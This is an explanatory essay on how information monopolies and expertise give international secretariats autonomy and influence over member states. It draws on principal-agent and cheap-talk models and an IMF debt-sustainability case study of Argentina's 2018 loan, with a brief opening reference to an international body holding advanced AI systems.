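# Information monopolies and technical expertise as sources of secretariat autonomy

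## Secretariats, member states and who knows what

An international organization is a body that governments set up, usually by treaty, to carry out a shared task. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that have run short of foreign currency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the World Health Organization (WHO) watches for epidemics. The governments that join are the member states, and formally they are in charge. But their ministers meet only once or twice a year, and the delegates who represent them in between cover many subjects and go home after a few years. The permanent staff work on one subject all the time, so on many questions they know more than the governments they serve. Scholars have long disputed how much power this gives the staff. The dispute also bears on the idea of placing the most capable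 AI systems in the hands of a single international body, whose staff might know things that no government could find out itself.

### How a decision is made

Most organizations have an assembly of all members and a smaller board that handles business between the assembly's meetings. The governing body is whichever organ of member states takes the decision in question, such as the IMF's Executive Board or the IAEA's Board of Governors. At the WHO each state has one vote, while at the IMF a country's votes depend largely on its financial stake. The secretariat is the permanent staff and their head, who may be called Managing Director, Director-General or Secretary-General. They come from many countries but work for the organization.

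A typical decision starts with the staff. They collect figures or send out inspectors, write up what they found, and often attach a draft decision for the governing body. The head of the secretariat sends the papers to the delegates days or weeks before the meeting. Delegates read them, ask their capitals for instructions, question the staff, and then adopt, amend or reject the draft. Afterwards the staff carry out the decision and report on the results, which means that much of the evidence about whether it worked comes from the people who proposed it.

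### Why governments delegate

Political scientists call this transfer of work delegation. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define it as a conditional grant of authority that lets one party act on behalf of another and that the grantor can revoke. They contrast it with a government acting alone, and with several governments agreeing on a policy that each carries out through its own laws, as they did when they restricted ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Governments that delegate go further and have an organization carry out the policy.

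States share an inspectorate partly because one is cheaper than fifty national ones, and small states could not afford their own. Inspection also takes specialist skills that need years to build, and most countries would use them too rarely to justify maintaining them at home. A shared inspectorate is also more credible. If one government announces that its rival is cheating on a nuclear treaty, others will suspect a motive, but the same verdict is harder to dismiss when it comes from inspectors who answer to all member states.

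Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, observe that most theories explain the creation of international organizations as a response to incomplete information and transaction costs, but pay little attention to what the organizations do afterwards. Yet a government that delegates because it lacks information will usually go on lacking it. If every member kept enough experts to check all the staff's work, delegation would save nothing, and if members could dictate the findings, the findings would lose their credibility. The result is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other does not. Governments can narrow this asymmetry, but they cannot eliminate it without giving up much of the benefit of delegating.

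### Principals, agents and the room they have

In economics, a principal is a party that delegates a task to another, the agent. Here the member states are the principals and the secretariat is their agent. Hawkins and colleagues count as principals only those who can both grant authority and revoke it. The US Congress, for example, becomes the president's principal when it authorizes the president to write environmental regulations and keeps the power to withdraw that authorization. Its power to impeach the president is not enough. By this standard, a single member state, however powerful, is seldom a secretariat's principal, because it usually cannot revoke the secretariat's authority by itself. When it gets its way by privately pressuring the staff, it bypasses the arrangement that all the members agreed to.

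Agency slack occurs when an agent acts in ways its principals do not want. The agent may put in too little effort (shirking) or move policy away from what the principals prefer and towards what it prefers itself (slippage). Autonomy is the range of actions a secretariat can take without member states directing or reversing them. It differs from slack because a secretariat can use it to serve its members well. A broad mandate does not guarantee autonomy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could largely choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but had little autonomy in practice because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

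Autonomy is also easier to measure than its effects. In *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues score it on eight indicators, each from 0 to 1. Four concern whether staff can form a view of their own: whether they share national backgrounds, stay for long, have leaders who rose from within and have a research department. The other four concern whether staff can act on that view: the power to draft the agenda, the power to punish members, the number of staff and the source of funding. An organization that finances itself scores high on funding, while one that depends on voluntary contributions scores low. Across nine secretariats, the researchers found no clear link between formal autonomy and how actively staff pushed policies of their own. Some secretariats with weak formal powers were not at all servile. Formal rules are therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and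 Bauer and colleagues claim only to measure the potential for influence.

A secretariat has influence when member states make a different decision than they would have made without it. An imaginary fisheries commission shows how this differs from autonomy. Ten coastal states share a stock of cod, their delegates set a total catch each year, and the commission's staff run the only survey of the stock. If the member states prescribe the survey method, approve the budget line by line and clear every sentence of the report, the staff have almost no autonomy. They still have a great deal of influence if the survey puts the safe catch at 60,000 tonnes and delegates who were about to agree on 100,000 settle for 60,000. If instead the staff may study and publish whatever they like, but the delegates leave the reports unread and divide the fish according to what their fleets demand, the staff have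 wide autonomy and no influence.

### Weber on official knowledge

The classic account of how knowledge gives officials power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). His *Economy and Society* was published after his death (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021). In *Bureaucracy*, a part of that work, Weber writes that a political master facing a trained official is in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people with the right to dismiss its officials. His example is Frederick the Great, the absolute ruler of Prussia, whose angry decrees abolishing serfdom failed because the administration treated them as an amateur's passing notions.

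Healy's *Official Secrets* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Weber distinguishes officials' technical knowledge from what they acquire in office. He argues that technical knowledge is enough by itself to give officials extraordinary power, and that their work also gives them a special knowledge of facts and a store of documents that nobody else has. The distinction matters for international organizations because a government that hires technical experts does not thereby gain a secretariat's inside knowledge or its documents. A finance ministry may recruit economists as good as the IMF's, but they will not have sat through the IMF's confidential talks with the borrowing country.

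Weber accepted that diplomats and soldiers need some secrecy. But he argued that officials extend it well beyond such needs to protect their position, and that they resist parliamentary investigations for the same reason. In his view, they prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and therefore powerless, at least as long as its ignorance does not harm their own interests. Officials who want a bigger budget or a new mandate have good reason to inform their masters, so they can volunteer information selectively as well as withhold it.

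Weber did not believe that experts always win. He denied that being indispensable makes anyone powerful, since slaves were indispensable to the economies that relied on them. He left open whether the power of officials was growing in modern states, a question to be settled case by case. He also described how rulers defend themselves by setting up councils in which experts keep one another in check. A constitutional king can often control his officials better than an absolute monarch can, because he learns things from public criticism that his officials do not tell him, while an absolute monarch depends on his officials for all his information. Private firms also know more about their own trade than any ministry does, because a firm loses money when it makes errors, while an official who gets a statistic wrong does not.

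In each of these examples, the ruler or firm has a rival source outside the bureaucracy that can supply or check the same information. For members of an international organization, rival sources include national intelligence services, central banks, universities and other international organizations. Members have very unequal access to them. The United States can draw on a treasury, spy satellites and national laboratories, while a small island state may have only a three-person mission that also covers six other organizations. The gap in knowledge between the secretariat and member states therefore varies by member, and for the largest it may hardly exist.

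Applying Weber to international bodies requires two cautions. His bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately pure model, and he warns in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that such types seldom occur in pure form. He also distinguishes authority, where people obey a command because it is a command, from the power of a large bank whose monopoly lets it dictate terms to its customers. An international secretariat can rarely command a government. Whatever power its knowledge gives it over its members is mostly like the bank's, and lasts only as long as they cannot get that knowledge elsewhere.

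### Four advantages

Weber's ingredients, set against the path that a decision takes through an organization, yield four advantages that a secretariat may have over its members:

- Holding the data. IAEA inspectors take samples and read instruments inside plants that other governments' officials cannot enter.
- Having the skill to interpret them. IMF economists turn a country's budget and debt figures into a forecast of whether it can repay, which many member governments lack the staff to redo.
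- Issuing the official assessment. A declaration of an international health emergency by the WHO's Director-General carries a standing that the same judgement from a university epidemiologist does not.
- Controlling when and in what words it reaches the governing body. Staff who circulate a long report two days before a vote leave delegates little time to ask anyone else about it.

A secretariat's advantage may lie in its data, its skill or its right to issue the official assessment, and it can have one without the others. Governments may supply all the figures themselves and still depend on the staff to interpret them. Rival sources weaken an advantage in data or skill. They have much less effect on the right to issue the assessment or decide its timing and wording, because the organization's rules and habits confer those rights, and members who object have to change the rules. On the scale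 used by Bauer and colleagues, for example, a secretariat scores highest for agenda control when its head drafts the agenda and nobody can remove an item before the meeting begins.

### A test of influence

Staff can know more than member states without using that advantage or affecting a decision. To test whether it mattered, researchers need to establish whether the decision differed from what the same governments, voting under the same rules, would have chosen if they had known what the staff knew. If it did, researchers also need to establish whether the secretariat or a powerful member caused the difference. If a large state openly outvotes the others and everybody has the facts, the decision may be unfair, but a gap in knowledge did not produce it.

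In the fisheries commission, the staff's honest survey had influence because it led delegates to cut the catch from 100,000 tonnes to 60,000. But the delegates chose what informed governments would choose, which is what they pay the staff to help them do. Suppose instead that the staff care more about conservation than the members do and report a safe catch of 45,000 tonnes. If the delegates adopt that figure, the slippage is the 15,000 tonnes between their decision and the informed choice. Or suppose that the state with the biggest fleet privately presses the head of the secretariat, and the report says 75,000. The published record would look much the same, with a staff figure and a vote that follows it, but the cause would be a member state using the secretariat's reputation.

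Real disputes involve the same ambiguity. Hawkins and colleagues start by noting that some critics see international organizations as runaway bureaucracies, while others see them as obedient tools of powerful Western states. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2024), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, give theoretical reasons to take the second view seriously. In their formal model, a secretariat tilts its recommendations towards the dominant state even though the two want different things. They argue that other members tolerate this only while the expertise, monitoring and shared costs are worth more to them than what they lose from the bias. A staff recommendation that suits Washington is therefore, on its own, weak evidence for either view.

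Nobody can observe what governments would have chosen if they had known what the staff knew. Researchers usually rely instead on leaked or declassified papers that show what the staff believed at the time, later inquiries, and the conduct of members that had other sources and so knew roughly what the staff knew. If these members voted the same way as those that relied on the staff for information, the staff's advantage probably did not decide the outcome, though pressure or a shared interest could also explain the agreement.

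Barnett and Finnemore argue that the staff of international organizations shape what governments want, as well as informing them, by defining categories such as "refugee" and tasks such as "development". If they are right, the secretariat has already influenced the choice that informed member states would have made, and the test will miss that influence. Even if the staff did not sway a particular vote, they may have shaped, over many years, how governments understood the question.

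## How an information advantage turns into influence

Governments know that secretariat staff are better informed than they are, and can guess that the staff have preferences of their own. A theory of secretariat influence therefore has to explain why governments would listen to the staff at all if they expect the staff to steer them. Economists have modeled this problem since the early 1980s, and some political scientists have adapted their models to international organizations.

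### Hidden action and hidden information

Members may be unable to see what the staff do, which economists call hidden action. For example, an inspector who reports a full day at a plant may have spent an hour there. Members may also see everything the staff do and still not learn what the staff know, which is hidden information. The inspector might stay all day, find something odd and leave it out of the report. Shirking depends mostly on hidden action, and slippage mostly on hidden information.

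The remedies also differ. Members can deal with hidden action by counting visits, comparing costs or paying for results, but these measures don't help when diligent staff choose what to tell them. Hawkins and colleagues note that delegating always involves some loss, because members must spend effort on contracts and monitoring even when the staff are entirely sincere. They distinguish autonomy, an unavoidable by-product of imperfect control, from discretion, which members grant on purpose, as when a commander orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics to him.

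The two problems overlap when learning takes resources. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies an expert who must spend resources to gather information before giving advice. The expert's bias can then show in what she chooses not to study. Members will not notice the questions that staff never investigated, though staff may report honestly on all the others.

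### A biased expert and a rational listener

The standard model of hidden information comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982). A better-informed expert sends a message to a less-informed decision-maker, who then makes a decision that affects both. Economists call such models "cheap talk" because the expert faces no direct penalty for any message and the decision-maker cannot verify it. The decision-maker is rational and knows the direction of the expert's bias.

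Suppose the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of an emergency budget that a situation requires. The staff know this number, but the member state considers every value equally likely. The staff want to spend 0.1 more than the situation requires. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what it wanted, so an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1.

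The staff cannot credibly report an exact figure here. Suppose they see that the true figure is 0.5. If the member believed whatever number it heard, the staff would say 0.6 and get what they want. But the member would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, so the staff would do better to say 0.7, and so on.

The member can believe a vaguer statement. If the staff say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", the member does best to choose the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the true figure is exactly 0.3, the staff want 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so they do not care which message they send. They prefer 0.15 when the figure is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so they tell the truth. A cut-off at 0.5 would fail because the member would then choose 0.25 or 0.75. Staff who saw 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would falsely say "above".

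With a bias of 0.1, the staff can credibly report two ranges but not three. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Dean 2017), uses a mirror-image version of this example to derive the general rule that neighbouring ranges must differ in length by four times the bias. Here, each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit, but three would need a total length of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. Three ranges would fit if the bias were under about 0.083, while at 0.25 or more the staff cannot credibly say anything.

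These limits are a best case because, as Dean points out, there is always another equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores the message. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that range-type equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct and they supplied a new proof.

The member has three options: ignore the staff, take their advice, or hand over the decision.

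| Arrangement | Decision | Member's expected squared loss | Staff's expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member decides blind | always 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Member takes the advice | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Member hands over the decision | true figure plus 0.1 | 0.010 | 0 |

Advice removes more than half of the loss from deciding blind, and handing over the decision removes most of the rest. Under advice, the bias makes the member's decisions less precise but does not mislead it on average. The member picks 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, as the true figure does. If the member hands over the decision, the result is always 0.1 too high, but it follows the facts exactly, so the member is better off than under advice.

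### Why members accept biased staff

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, generalized this comparison. A principal would rather give a better-informed agent control than ask for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A government may therefore choose freely, and with good reason, to leave a decision to staff it knows are biased.

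The example shows that the less a member knows, the more staff bias the member should accept when handing over a decision. Suppose the member knows only that the right decision lies somewhere in a range of width W, with all values equally likely. If the member decides without advice, the average squared error is W²/12. If the staff decide, it is b², where b is their bias, however wide the range. Handing over is therefore better when b is less than W/√12, or about 0.29W. Taking advice does not change this limit, because in this example handing over is better than taking advice whenever the staff can say anything credible. When b is between 0.25W and 0.29W, the member should ignore the staff's advice but still let them decide.

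In the imaginary fisheries commission, the staff want a catch 15,000 tonnes below what the members would choose if informed. If the members know only that the safe catch lies between 40,000 and 100,000 tonnes, they can tolerate a bias of up to about 17,300 tonnes and should let the staff set the figure. If the members' own survey ships narrow the range to a width of 40,000 tonnes, the limit drops to about 11,500 tonnes and the members do better to decide for themselves, even though the staff's views and skill have not changed. Doubling the width of the range doubles the bias the members will tolerate and, because losses grow with the square of the bias, quadruples the loss they will accept.

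The figure of 0.29 depends on the evenly spread range and the squared losses, and the general pattern has exceptions. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) find that when the number of possible states of the world is limited and bias is intermediate, principals do not always give more leeway to agents who share their goals, nor do they always give more when they themselves are more uncertain.

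Handing the decision to staff works only if the member does not correct the result. If the staff set the budget at 0.6, a member who knows their bias can infer that 0.5 was enough and cut it. Staff who expect the cut will ask for 0.7, and both sides are back to cheap talk. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One explanation is that staff who fear a veto will propose whatever is likely to pass, so the member learns less about the facts from the proposal. Governing bodies that can amend or reject the staff's drafts have kept at least a veto, and formally they have not handed over anything.

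This matters much less for yes-or-no decisions. *Accept or Reject* considers an agent who recommends projects to a principal with no information of its own. The agent recommends some projects that are slightly bad for the principal, along with enough good ones that accepting them all remains the principal's best policy. Suppose the staff propose eight loans, six that serve the members well and two that serve only the staff's purposes. Members who cannot tell them apart will approve all eight if the six are worth enough. A stronger bias lets more bad projects through. The result is the same as if the agent had formal power to decide, so a board that votes on staff proposals it cannot assess has in effect handed the decision to the staff. Staff who also choose which draft goes to a vote have a further advantage, even when everybody has the facts.

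### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe this gap between statute and practice as one between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. They build on Weber's observation that officials can control an organization they do not own. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each work to learn about possible projects, and the subordinate then recommends one. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's choice, because she might do worse by picking blindly and their interests overlap at least partly.

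In a hypothetical example, members inform themselves on 20 per cent of decisions and the staff on 80 per cent, and the staff's favourite project is worth 70 per cent as much to the members as their own. The staff then choose the project in 64 per cent of cases and the members in 20 per cent, and in the rest nobody knows enough to act. If their own best project is worth 1 to the members, they receive an average of 0.2 plus 0.64 times 0.7, or about 0.65. If the members study half of all decisions and the staff work as hard as before, the members' average rises to 0.78. But staff who expect members to overrule them have less reason to investigate. If the staff now inform themselves on only 40 per cent of decisions, the members end up with 0.64, slightly below the original 0.65, despite the effort of studying more decisions.

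Aghion and Tirole describe conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, several of which are common in international organizations. Overloaded superiors cannot study every file. Urgency leaves no time for investigation, and they note that company directors who wait for the documents before examining the annual report usually have to approve it. Having several superiors also weakens oversight, because a superior who checks the staff's work does all the checking but gets only part of the benefit. A delegate who spends a month examining a staff forecast does so on behalf of nearly two hundred governments, most of which will contribute nothing. Requiring superiors to agree unanimously before they intervene protects the staff further.

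Formal authority can also reduce how much members learn from their staff. Subordinates whose goals differ sharply from their superior's may withhold information that the superior could use against them, although being subordinate can encourage them to share it when the goals are close. A governing body that overrules its staff when it dislikes their findings may therefore receive fewer findings.

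### When governments believe a warning

Some organizations cannot make policy decisions for a government and can only warn it about its own policy. If a health agency is known for caution, its warnings will seem habitual. Earlier theory suggested that governments would believe such an adviser only when it spoke against its known leaning. Fang and Stone (2012), in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, look for conditions under which governments can also believe a warning that fits that leaning.

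The model has a government, an international organization and a domestic expert. The chance of a crisis is 50%. The organization receives an imperfect private signal about whether there is one and issues a public message. The government then either sets policy itself or leaves it to the expert, who is better informed than the organization. Only the government bears the burden of changing policy, so both advisers are more ready to recommend change than it would like.

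Suppose the organization's signal is right 70 per cent of the time and the expert's 90 per cent, and the organization sees no sign of a crisis. If it says so, the government does nothing, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If it raises a false alarm and the government calls in a neutral expert, the error rate falls to 10 per cent. The organization therefore has reason to exaggerate, and because the government knows this, it ignores all warnings. Now suppose the expert might be an activist who orders emergency measures whatever the facts. With an activist in charge, a false alarm leads to the wrong policy 70 per cent of the time. If the chance that the expert is an activist is more than one in three, the organization prefers to report honestly that it sees no crisis. Its warnings then carry information, and the government can act on them unless the measures cost too much.

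An expert who always favours doing nothing does not deter the organization from raising false alarms. Such an expert would do what the government was going to do anyway, so the organization risks nothing by raising one in the hope that a neutral expert turns up. In Fang and Stone's account, an organization is therefore most believable when it is more moderate than the domestic experts it would empower.

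Fang and Stone illustrate the mechanism with Chinese climate policy. In 2007, the year of a major report by the UN's climate panel, the Politburo devoted a study session to climate change for the first time, and Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked on renewable energy for cars, became science minister. The example fits the idea that organizations work by strengthening domestic experts, but it is weak evidence for the claim about activists, because a government already changing course for its own reasons might have made the same appointment.

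### Staff who fear losing a vote

The staff in these models care about policy, but in the 2021 draft of their paper, Malis and colleagues assume that the staff care only about getting many projects approved and not losing votes. Each project has a public value, which the staff and the members can estimate only roughly, and a separate political value to one dominant state. The staff can recommend a project of high public value on its merits. They would turn down a project of middling public value unless the dominant state wants it and that state's votes make approval likely. In that case, they recommend it even if the dominant state hasn't asked them to.

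The model is based on the World Bank, where the United States held about 16 per cent of the votes in March 2021. This is far too few to pass a project alone, so the other members' opinion of the staff's recommendation matters. The more accurate the staff's assessments, the more closely those members follow them and the less the dominant state gains from its large vote. Expertise therefore partly protects the staff from the dominant state. It also gives that state a reason to prefer staff who are only moderately good, and the state may threaten to leave if the staff become too good at separating useful projects from political ones.

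The bias here has a different source from the one in Dessein's argument, and it harms different members. When ordinary members rely on the staff because they know little, the staff may act on the preferences of the largest shareholder. If those members mistake these preferences for the staff's own, they may tighten control through the board, where that shareholder has the most votes.

### What weakens the advantage

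The most direct remedy is a second expert. A rival source narrows the range W and so reduces the bias that members will accept. It can also discipline the staff before anyone consults it, since they risk embarrassment if a member has contrary evidence. However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when there are several experts, or when the person they advise has outside information, experts reveal more in some settings and less in others.

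How much a rival source of expertise limits the secretariat's influence also depends on what the rival can check. University economists who rework a secretariat's forecast from the secretariat's own figures can catch a bad assumption, but they will repeat any error in the data. Spy satellite images can contradict the data, but if only one government has the satellite, the other members must decide whether to believe that government, which may be more biased than the staff. Hiring more skilled staff for the secretariat is not a simple solution either. In *Advice and Competence*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2025) find that in a wide class of circumstances an adviser's competence is in tension with the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

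*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so that a sender can withhold it but cannot lie. An audit moves an organization towards the second situation. Staff silence then becomes informative, but only to members who know that the withheld information exists. A member who knows that a survey took place but does not see the results will suspect that they contradict the staff's proposal.

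Staff may welcome audits. In the budget example, their expected loss is 0.041 when the member takes their vague advice. If an audit made exact reports credible, the member would always choose the true figure and the staff's loss would fall to 0.010. They would lose any chance of the extra 0.1, but the member would no longer discount everything they say. Only staff who expect members to hand over the decision anyway would be worse off.

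Reputation should help too, since an organization that has misled its members may lose their trust for years. But the wish to look competent also distorts advice. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, study experts who want to appear well informed and whom others judge by comparing their advice with what happened. Such experts can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength, for example that things will get worse but not how much worse. Observers also learn only slowly which experts are good.

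### When the assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that members know exactly how biased the staff are. If members misjudge the bias, delegating can leave them worse off than deciding for themselves. A member that believes the bias is 0.1 will let the staff decide, but if the bias is really 0.4, its expected loss is 0.16, nearly twice the 0.083 from deciding without the staff's information. Members who know the least about a subject have the most to gain from relying on the staff, but they are also the most likely to misjudge the bias, because members can estimate it only from past cases in which they eventually learned the truth.

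The members of a governing body also differ in how much they know. If the staff's bias is 0.1, a small state that knows nothing should let the staff decide. A large state whose own agencies have narrowed the range to 0.2 can tolerate a bias of only about 0.06, so it should overrule them. Which state prevails depends on the voting rules and on whether the small state trusts the large one. The number of listeners can also change what experts are willing to say. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, considers several advisers who each hold one piece of the information. Their talk conveys nothing to a single listener but can convey everything to several. Conclusions about one expert and one government may therefore not hold for a secretariat with many departments that advises a board.

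Finally, both reputation and estimates of bias depend on someone later finding out what was true. This is possible for a cod stock, which another survey can measure the next year, but much harder for a warning that leads governments to act. If the crisis does not come, members will often be unable to tell whether the measures prevented it or the staff exaggerated the danger.

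## How the IMF judges whether a country can repay, and Argentina in 2018

Before the International Monetary Fund lends to a government, its staff judge whether that government can service its debt without default or a restructuring, in which creditors accept less money or later payment. They record this judgment in a debt sustainability analysis (DSA). A DSA starts from a formula, but the staff may reach a different conclusion. Researchers can therefore compare the formula's result with the staff's conclusion and, a few years later, with what happened to the debt.

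### What the verdict decides

The IMF's judgment of whether a country can repay matters most for loans above its normal limits. Staff sort the countries that ask for such loans into three zones, according to *Exceptional Access Criteria Part II* (Erce 2024), a paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office.

| Zone | Staff's finding | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Debt is sustainable with high probability | The IMF can lend while the country pays its creditors on time |
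| Grey | Debt is sustainable, but not with high probability | The IMF can lend if other financing improves the odds and protects its money |
| Red | Debt is unsustainable | The IMF can lend only alongside a restructuring, or equivalent help from other governments |

In 2016, the grey option replaced an exemption that the IMF had created for Greece. A country in the grey zone can qualify if it still borrows from private investors and enough of its debt stays in private hands for a later restructuring. But the rules include no method for measuring market access and no threshold for private debt, so the staff devised their own tests.

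Member states adopted the original criteria in 2002, partly because the IMF's earlier discretion had exposed it to political pressure to lend to countries that probably could not repay. This pressure comes from creditors who want their money back and from the borrower, whose finance minister may lose his job. *Getting Debt Sustainability Analysis Right* (Henning 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes DSAs as a defense against it. Governments had in effect limited their own discretion by letting a staff finding restrict what they could approve.

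### The arithmetic

The main inputs are the size of the debt, interest rates, economic growth, the government's budget and the exchange rate. Staff get many of the figures from the borrowing government. Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis*, cite evidence that some low-income governments hide debts to get a better verdict. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

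change in debt ratio = (r − g)/(1 + g) × last year's debt ratio − primary surplus

The debt ratio is debt as a percentage of GDP, the country's yearly output. In this calculation, r is the real interest rate and g is real economic growth. The primary surplus is the government's revenue minus its spending other than interest, also as a percentage of GDP. When r is higher than g, the debt grows faster than the economy unless the government runs a large enough primary surplus.

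Suppose that debt is 130 per cent of GDP, the real interest rate is 3 per cent and the primary surplus is 1.5 per cent of GDP. If the economy grows by 2 per cent, the first term is 0.01/1.02 × 130, or about 1.3 points. The surplus is larger than this, so the debt ratio falls by 0.2 points. If growth is only 1 per cent, the first term is about 2.6 points and the ratio rises by 1.1. The ratio is stable when growth is about 1.8 per cent. After five years, the ratio is about 129 per cent with 2 per cent growth and 136 per cent with 1 per cent growth.

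A member state can check this sum quickly, but it cannot show in advance that growth will be 1 per cent rather than 2. The inputs also affect one another. If the government cuts spending to raise its surplus to 2 per cent, and this reduces growth from 2 to 1 per cent, the ratio rises by 0.6 points.

The IMF's fuller version adds inflation and the exchange rate, which can outweigh everything else. If half the debt in the example is in dollars and the dollar becomes 20 per cent more expensive in real terms, the ratio rises by about 13 points.

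A debt forecast can be accurate even when its assumptions are wrong, because the errors can offset each other. Erce finds no significant average error in the projected change in debt for countries with very large loans. Overoptimistic budget forecasts made the projections too low by about 1.5 points of GDP, and exchange rates added another 1.6 points. But an error on real interest costs made them too high by about 2.5 points, which offset most of this.

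### The signal and the override

For countries that borrow on the markets, staff in 2012 began using a tool that compared debt and financing needs with warning levels. It did not assign countries to zones, so in 2015 staff added an internal tool that did. This second tool combined a decision tree, an index of warning signs and a statistical estimate of the probability of default, and its usual threshold for a "high probability" of sustainability was 80 per cent. Some of the staff Erce interviewed considered it a black box, and the documents for individual loans did not mention it. A new framework replaced both tools in 2022 and set stricter rules for departing from the mechanical signal, but the final finding still depends on staff judgment.

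The IMF and the World Bank share a separate framework for low-income countries. As Henning explains, staff first grade a country's capacity to carry debt as weak, medium or strong, partly on the basis of World Bank employees' opinions of its institutions. They then compare their forecasts with thresholds derived from past debt crises. For example, yearly payments on foreign public debt should stay below 10 per cent of exports for countries graded weak, 15 per cent for medium and 21 per cent for strong. Staff use these comparisons to rate the country as low risk, moderate risk, high risk or "in distress", which helps decide whether the World Bank offers grants or loans. Staff override the mechanical rating in about 20 per cent of cases and have to explain why.

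Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion*, studied these overrides by comparing official ratings with those the mechanical rules implied. They used internal data on all 377 DSAs for low-income countries between December 2006 and January 2015. Countries politically aligned with the major shareholders were more likely to get a better rating than the rules gave them, especially in election years and when the mechanical result was borderline. Part of this could be sound judgment, since a country with powerful allies may well get help before it defaults, but that does not easily explain the election-year effect.

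For countries that borrow on the markets, staff overrides mostly made the verdicts less accurate, which suggests that they did not reflect real knowledge. Erce cites the IMF's review of its framework, which found that judgment worsened the mechanical signal in 70 per cent of the cases where staff used it. In the three later loans he examined, judgment brought the verdict closer to the outcome for Egypt in 2020 but did not improve it for Ecuador in 2020 or Argentina in 2018. Three loans prove little, but the 70 per cent figure is harder to dismiss because the IMF found it when examining its own work.

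### Argentina in 2018

In June 2018, after investors fled the Argentine peso, the IMF approved a loan of $50 billion. Staff lowered the internal tool's green signal to grey, so at this stage their rating was more cautious than the tool's. Argentina was the first country to get a loan under the grey-zone rules. Staff argued that it still had some access to markets. They also required that there be two dollars of privately held foreign-currency debt for every dollar Argentina would owe the IMF at the peak, so that a later restructuring could free up money to repay the IMF.

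The peso kept falling. When staff prepared the first review of the loan, some runs of the tool came out red on all three components. Staff ran it many more times, and the later versions came out grey. The final report kept Argentina in the grey zone. In October the Executive Board raised the loan to about $56 billion, or 1,277 per cent of the country's quota, its financial stake in the IMF. Erce reports a strong perception that staff had "reverse engineered" the assessment by choosing inputs to get the result they wanted.

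Part of the change may have a more innocent explanation. A DSA assumes that the government will carry out the policies it has promised in return for the loan, so new promises can legitimately move a result from red to grey. Argentina had now agreed to balance its primary budget in 2019, a year earlier than planned. But by the fourth review, staff again had to tone down the mechanical signal considerably to keep the country in the grey zone. The loan program went off track during the fifth review, and Argentina restructured its debt in 2020.

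After the first review, some people inside the IMF had already concluded that the debt was unsustainable, and two departments disagreed sharply over whether Argentina met the criterion. Even so, the idea of asking for a restructuring won no support, and the Argentine government considered it unacceptable. The IMF had also lent without other official partners. If it stopped lending, Argentina would probably default, and the IMF was by then one of Argentina's largest creditors.

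The staff probably did not steer the Board towards a loan it did not want. Erce's interviewees named Argentina as one of the few cases in which the staff's judgment seemed to differ from what the Board and management wanted. The large shareholders also had treasuries that could follow the peso and make their own forecasts. Directors without such help were in a weaker position, because the loan documents reported a grey verdict and did not mention the tool that had produced the red runs.

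The grey finding probably still affected the decision. A red one would have forced the Board to demand a restructuring, refuse the money or openly change its rules. The grey one let the Board lend more without doing any of these, and would have done so even if every director had privately doubted it.

### The case for judgment

A formula on its own would also make many mistakes. Henning cites a study in which von Luckner and colleagues at the World Bank tested a very large number of statistical models on low-income countries. Even the best models missed about a third of crises and raised false alarms in about a third of the cases without one. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries are heading for a crisis. Such a model would flag about 7 of them, along with 30 of the 90 healthy countries, so four out of five alarms would be false. If the IMF acted on every alarm, it would push many countries into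 restructurings they did not need, which can damage banks and cut off credit.

Whether a government repays also depends largely on politics. In 2021 staff rated Kenya's debt sustainable based on promised tax and spending reforms. In 2024 a popular uprising against the tax measures threw the program off track. An economist who knew the country might have foreseen that risk, which a model could not capture. Henning says IMF staff analyse domestic politics but seldom write their analysis down, for fear of appearing to interfere. Political guesses then enter the DSA as assumptions about growth or the budget, where outsiders cannot recognize them.

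Optimism in the baseline forecast is also a problem for studies of overrides, because a count of overrides would miss it. In 2021 staff found Ghana's debt sustainable provided that the government carried out its budget plan. Officially, they had not applied any judgment in reaching that finding, since the optimism was already in the baseline. Within a year Ghana conceded that it needed a comprehensive restructuring.

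According to Erce, a 2017 IMF study of the framework for low-income countries found that judgment constrained by well-chosen mechanical rules tended to do better than strict rules alone.

### Whose bias is it?

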